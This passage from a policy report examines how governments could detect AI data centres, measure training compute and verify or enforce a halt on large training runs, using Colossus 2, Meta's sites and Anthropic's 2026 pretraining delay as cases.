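The estimates are often good. The model used the seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity of a site's cooling equipment could be as much as double or half the estimate, but where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. A separate analysis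 suggests that 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Images can also expose inaccurate company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. The builder said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

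Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and expects to miss many below 100 megawatts. Some large sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

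### How small a site can be before it is missed

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper relies on a test of Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centers in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

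The difference comes from the cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are rare on buildings that small. A data center with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

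Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A data center drawing 100 kilowatts, enough to run about 100 H100s, would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

A cluster of 15,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, is just large enough for outsiders to detect. A developer willing to wait 289 days could do the same run with about 5,000 H100s, which outsiders might not detect. The detection limit also depends on power, and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will have about 2,300 H100 equivalents per megawatt in late 2028. A 10-megawatt site with chips that efficient could perform 10^26 operations in about 64 days.

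Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents could escape notice, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A chip registry could narrow the search.

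### Signs of activity from outside

Once a site is known, outsiders can often tell that it is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* concludes that two buildings at a Meta data center are operating because cooling fans appear blurred by motion and cars are parked at the entrances. Thermal satellite images can show more. SatVu, a company that sells them, says one of its images shows which parts of an American data center are active.

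Air pollution provides another clue. A gas power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies electricity to Colossus 2. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure the plant's NOx emissions. After February 2026 they averaged 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times what the researchers would expect from the 41 permanent turbines in the plant's permit. Most of the turbines running were temporary and lacked the required pollution controls. The researchers could not have detected the plant's emissions at the expected level.

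Even at this plant, studies disagree about when the pollution became detectable. Gauld and colleagues detected it in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) estimates emissions of 19 to 120 kilograms an hour in the first eight months, and its method showed no statistically clear increase until data from May 2026 were included.

All this evidence is about a site's power use, which a training run may barely change. Suppose SpaceX uses a tenth of Colossus 2 for the hypothetical run of 10^27 operations that starts in February 2027. The run would raise the site's power use by about a tenth if the chips had been idle, and by much less if SpaceX had been using them to answer users' questions. The margin of error in Gauld and colleagues' average is 19 percent, so their method could not detect the run.

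Direct readings of the site's power would be more precise, but ordinary variation in power use could still hide a large training run. Epoch AI notes that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. At Eagle Mountain, the difference between those two levels could power roughly 30,000 H100 equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

### Counting operations

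Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a cluster has performed. The simplest version takes the ceiling that a cloud provider can work out from its bills and multiplies it by utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips actually reach:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Epoch AI estimates that Eagle Mountain has the equivalent of 151,000 H100s. If they all ran at 40 percent of top speed for 30 days (2.592 million seconds), they would perform:

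151,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the threshold in California's law, so Meta could complete a reportable run there in about ten days. Like a cloud bill, though, the total gives only an upper limit on the size of any one run.

The result also depends on bit length, as the 2024 cluster threshold did. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. For that example, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 operations at the H100's 16-bit speed and 3.1 × 10^26 at its 8-bit speed.

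An inspector with access to the machines could measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and network equipment can measure how much data passes between chips. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, to help catch customers who split a training run among several providers. Google could similarly move a run between its many sites, so an inspector would have to add up the operations at all of them.

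### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means trying to identify what kind of work a chip is doing without reading the code or data. It is possible because training involves extra steps. A model answering a question performs only a "forward pass", which turns the input into an output. During training, a backward pass follows each forward pass to calculate how to improve the model, and then the model's weights are updated. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computing for the same amount of text.

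Heim and colleagues cite research on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains technical measurements from more than 3,000 workloads. Classifiers trained on these data distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. The result is encouraging, although telling architectures apart is not quite the same as telling whether a model is being trained or used.

Heim and colleagues also give reasons why accuracy might be lower at a frontier cluster. Researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in a commercial data center, and they tested few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. At that rate, a regulator that classified the work at each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's November list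 once a day would get about five wrong every day.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) addresses some of these problems. Rahman and Tajdari used the built-in sensors on nine models of Nvidia chip to record nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over about 1,400 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they left one chip model out of the training data and then tested the classifier on that chip, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work.

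This largely answers the concern about different kinds of chips, but not the one about scale. The largest machines in the tests had eight data center chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Scale might make detection easier, because thousands of chips working in step give an inspector many readings of the same run. Rahman and Tajdari found training easier to recognise on several chips than on one. But they ran the workloads themselves, so a commercial cluster could produce patterns that were not in their data.

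The classifier was less reliable when the researchers disguised the training. When tested on the hardest disguises that were new to it, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the training. Disguising a run usually slows it down, which would be expensive at frontier scale.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and use may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. A classifier that looked only for long, steady training could mistake much of this work for ordinary use.

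### When the company controls the instruments

These methods work best when one company takes the measurements and another trains the model. At Colossus 2, SpaceX does both. It controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could be useless there even if it is just as accurate.

They list the protections needed to trust built-in sensors in this situation. The readings would have to come from a part of the chip that the operator could not alter. The chip would have to sign them with a key built into the hardware, so that nobody could substitute readings from another chip or an earlier day. The monitoring software would need similar protection against replacement. They think designing such hardware is now the harder part of the problem.

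An inspector could bring a separate instrument instead of relying on the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings, including for models that were new to it. The weight update was especially recognisable because it draws power in a different pattern from the other steps.

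SpaceX could not falsify these readings with software, but it would have to let someone install the probe. The probe would also need a tamper-evident case, which shows damage if anyone opens or moves it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. They tested only one chip, so nobody can yet tell from their results how many probes a large cluster would need.

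Electric utilities already meter the power they supply, which gives a government a record that does not come from the company. For example, the Memphis utility said in May 2025 that it was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 megawatts. But a utility's records would not include the electricity that Colossus 2 gets from its dedicated gas plant.

### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues identify six approaches that could each provide largely independent evidence about a large cluster.

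| Approach | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power or other physical signs, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Sensors, secure enclosures and trusted computers still need development |
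| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people and communications | Other countries may be unable to verify it |

Approaches that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think a determined operator could probably get around the technical approaches until much more research is done. The 2026 experiments have made progress on recognising training, but much less on protecting the instruments.

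Analog sensors would let inspectors compare the computing a company declares with an estimate of everything its site did. Suppose Meta declares training runs at Eagle Mountain that add up to 2 × 10^26 operations in a month. A trusted computer repeats small parts of those runs to check that they produce the results Meta claims. If inspectors estimate from the power meters that the site performed 3 × 10^26 operations, Meta has to explain the remaining 10^26, which is enough for another reportable run. The meters would have to be accurate, and the inspectors would need a good model of how much power each kind of work uses.

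Baker and colleagues want methods that would work even against a government determined to hide a violation. A domestic regulator could accept simpler methods, because it can require a company to admit inspectors and punish it for refusing. An inspector could count the chips at Prometheus, check how they are connected, and install sealed power meters. If Meta also had to declare its large training runs in advance, the inspector would know which chips to look at. These checks would make a false declaration much riskier, although they could not rule one out.

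Some methods are further off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes detecting training by watching for repeated changes to a model's weights in memory, and estimates that this could take up to three years to develop. It presents identifying training from the precision of the numbers a chip uses as less promising, since some companies use low-precision numbers for training large models too.

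### Employees as a source of evidence

An employee can tell a regulator what a power meter cannot measure, such as what a model is for, whether managers have approved a larger run, or whether a declaration left something out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers and people close to them, and using financial records to detect chip rentals or hiring. It notes that data centers and chips are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, so human sources matter even more for work that needs few chips.

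An employee's tip can be wrong or incomplete, so a regulator would need a way to check it. If the regulator had sealed meters at the site, it could look up the readings for the chips and dates the employee named. Without meters, it could interview other staff separately and demand the company's logs. A company that had falsified its logs would have to make them agree with what every witness remembered.

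## What could a government do with each kind of cluster in a halt?

If a developer refused to stop training on a rented or partner-owned cluster, a government could order the provider to cut off the developer's access. A self-owned cluster, or a hyperscaler's in-house one, has no outside provider that could do this. The government would have to rely on the company it was trying to restrain, or shut down the whole site by force. Reporting rules, registers and licenses would mainly help the government find the training runs and check that they had stopped.

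A government would also need the legal power to order a halt. A licensing law could include that power, but a reporting rule or a register would not, so the example below assumes the government has it.

### An order to stop within three days

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the US government orders every developer to stop, within three days, any training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations. Four runs are under way, one in each arrangement. Each began on 1 February and, like the SpaceX run imagined earlier, would perform 10^27 operations over 99 days. When the order arrives, each has performed about 2.8 × 10^26 operations.

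Under today's rules, the government can address the order to the developers, because it knows who they are. It doesn't have a list of their training runs, so it has to send the same order to every developer that might have a run.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can stop the run | Who can confirm that it stopped | Who might notice a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | Anthropic, on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud | Anthropic or Amazon | Anthropic and Amazon | Amazon, or another provider if the run moves |
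| Partner-owned cluster | Anthropic, at New Carlisle | Anthropic or Amazon | Anthropic and Amazon, which has invested in it | Amazon, or another provider if the run moves |
| Self-owned cluster | SpaceX, at Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX's staff |
| In-house training | Meta, at Prometheus | Meta | Meta | Meta's staff |

In the two cases that involve Amazon, the government should also send the order to Amazon, which otherwise has no duty to act. Amazon could then close the account or withdraw the chips, and its usage records would show when the work stopped.

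Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so if a government stopped a training run, Anthropic could resume it from the latest copy at another provider. Customer-identification rules that covered American customers would help enforce the halt, because the new provider could check the customer's name against the order.

Anthropic's leased TPUs are harder to classify. The finance company that owns them does not run them. Fluidstack helps run the sites, so it is better placed to switch them off.

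If SpaceX refused to stop, officials could go to court or have someone cut the power to Colossus 2. Cutting the power would also shut down the part of the site that Anthropic rents, including any user services running there. A government might hesitate to do that based only on a suspicion.

Even with a short deadline, a developer could get around the order by adding chips to its run. If SpaceX could move its run onto all of Colossus 2, then in the three days allowed it could double the number of operations the run had already completed, and in about seven days it could finish the rest. Expanding a run tenfold overnight would be difficult, and SpaceX would have to take back the chips it rents out. Still, the order should forbid developers from adding chips once they receive it.

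### A real order, in June 2026

The US government has already ordered an AI company to withdraw models, though not to stop training. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic received the directive that Friday afternoon and said the same day that it had taken both models offline (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). They stayed off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

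This shows that a developer may obey an order quickly even when it disagrees and is the only developer named. But any customer could check whether Fable 5 was offline, and customers cannot see whether a training run has stopped. The directive also relied on export controls and concerned access by foreigners, so it is weak evidence that the government could use the same power to stop Americans from training a model in Ohio.

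### Adding self-reports

Now suppose companies must report their large training runs, including those on their own chips. The government then has a list of all four runs, with the planned size and responsible executive for each, and can send the halt order to those executives. Each executive must declare when the run stopped and keep the logs.

SpaceX is still the only company that can stop the run at Colossus 2, and it makes the declaration itself. But a false declaration is now an offence for which a named person is responsible, and employees who know the run is continuing can report that offence. A restart would require a new report, which a company intending to break the halt would not file.

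*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, if the penalties were harsh. The group would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies. An auditor could look at SpaceX's job schedules on the day of the deadline, while a whistleblower might take weeks to come forward.

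### Adding a register

A register of clusters would help most with catching training runs that restart during a halt. Officials could send the halt order to the owner of every large cluster, including those with no declared training run, and would know which sites to inspect. If SpaceX stopped a run at Colossus 2 and resumed it at another registered site, inspectors would at least have that site's address.

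SpaceX could also resume the run on a cluster too small to require registration, but slowly. With 50,000 H100s, just under the 2024 threshold if that threshold is read as counting 8-bit operations, the rest of the run would take about seven months at 40 percent of top speed. With 15,000, it would take almost two years. A register with that threshold could support a halt lasting a few months better than one lasting several years, especially as training methods improve.

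Registering a cluster gives the government no additional physical control over it. Registration would also do little to confirm that training had stopped, because the registry entry for Colossus 2 would be the same before and after the deadline.

### Adding licenses

If each site had its own license, the government could order a halt by suspending part of that license. SpaceX would lose permission to train large models at Colossus 2 but could keep serving users. If the license also provided for resident inspectors and sealed meters, the government would have independent evidence that training had stopped, perhaps within hours, and a good chance of noticing a restart.

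SpaceX would still control the machines unless the license gave inspectors a way to disconnect them. But if SpaceX disobeyed a halt order, it could lose permission to run the site, along with the rent Anthropic pays for space there, so it would have good reason to comply even before anyone disconnected the machines.

A halt would be easier to inspect if it covered all training, not just large runs, because inspectors would not have to measure the size of each run. AI Futures Project suggests such a halt, in which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Meta would need an exception for its recommender systems, which use about half of its chips. Companies could evade the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the group would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

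What a government halts matters because a finished model can still improve. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, restricting the use of models and restricting post-training (further training after a model's main run) as separate capacities. The order of 1 March counts only large runs, so it might leave developers free to do a great deal of post-training and to make extensive use of their models.

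### Anthropic's delay as a test case

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nobody ordered the delay, but it is close to what a government would want to verify in a halt.

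Outsiders cannot confirm a pause in pretraining from public records. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Satellite images would not help, since the chips would be in use either way.

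Confirming the delay would take evidence that Anthropic had planned to start in November and that it did not start a large run before January. The plan would appear in internal documents and chip reservations. If the September 2024 reporting proposal had become law, and Anthropic had planned the November run by 15 October, it would also have had to report the run to the Commerce Department by that date. Officials could have compared that filing with the next one in January, though the law would normally have kept both secret.

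Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which supply Anthropic's compute, could each look for tens of thousands of chips working in step, which would be evidence that a training run had begun. Their bills would be less useful, because Anthropic owes large minimum payments even for capacity it leaves idle. To rule out a run somewhere else, an investigator would need records from all four companies and from the sites with leased TPUs.

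Independent evaluators are the other possible source. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the evaluation group, was getting access similar to an employee's. The post lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including training compute figures, between 12 August and 29 October. That review ended a month before Amodei's announcement, so it can't confirm the delay.

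A later review could, but the public might not see the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they report it. Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. A government that relied on evaluators in a halt would have to guarantee their access by law.

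Anthropic's delay is easier to check because the company rents most of its hardware, so an investigator could ask its suppliers for usage records. If Meta announced the same delay for a model it trains on Prometheus, there would be no supplier to ask. OpenAI's pause earlier in the year was also self-reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its own training after a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, responded to temporary changes of pace by asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Fortune, 2026).

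Even a confirmed delay may slow progress very little. Anthropic has not paused smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, the company could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 operations in six weeks at 40 percent of top speed. Small experiments using a tenth of that would total more than three times California's threshold, even if none reached it individually.

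In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The forecast covers one company over six weeks, and a long halt on all large runs would presumably have a much larger effect. But it suggests that even a perfectly verified halt could gain a government little time if the order did not restrict research.

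### Whether to build the capacity in advance

Supporters of early preparation argue that a government cannot build these systems in a crisis. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier development deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to create them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI on demand an "Off Switch". It argues that people who disagree about whether to halt AI should still agree that humanity ought to have the ability to do so.

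The 2023 US order for a register of large clusters had still produced no final rule when President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later. But the Commerce Department had sent its first mandatory survey within three months of the order, so a government in a hurry could collect some of the same information much sooner. Permits with inspectors would take longer, since someone has to write the conditions, hire staff and install meters.

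AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with essentially no preparation, although some measures might need approval from Congress, and preparation would make a slowdown more effective and less costly. This seems right about issuing the order, because few companies train frontier models and the government knows them all. It is less convincing about enforcement against a company training on its own chips, because on the first day officials would have little to rely on beyond the company's word and any employees willing to report violations.

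AI Futures Project expects that if countries began an international halt without a way to check each other, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, including those that serve ordinary users. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments waited until catastrophically dangerous systems existed, they would have to monitor the use of models as well as training, and oversee even small clusters that could run such systems.

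Critics worry that a government would also use this power for other purposes. After the June order, Combs (2026) appeared under the headline *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the government's security concerns, and said that blocking unsafe deployments should be part of a transparent process set out in statute. Amodei still wants the government to be able to block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk, subject to "a well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Lifland's response).

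The three schemes carry different amounts of this risk. A register gives officials information but no power to stop anyone. A license they could suspend site by site would let them close Colossus 2 and leave Prometheus running, which makes a quick right of appeal especially important. AI Futures Project makes the related point that limits on compute apply to every frontier company alike and leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case judgments of risk. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), some critics of the July statement also suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them.

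Better drafting would do less to answer the objection about rival countries. A US register and US licenses would not cover Chinese clusters, and a government that could see all its own large clusters might overestimate its control over AI as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

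Any estimate of how long the United States could wait is guesswork. AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Better information about Chinese hardware would improve such estimates only a little, and the available information is poor. For example, published estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus imply that a training run the size of Grok 4's would take between 52 and about 200 days there.
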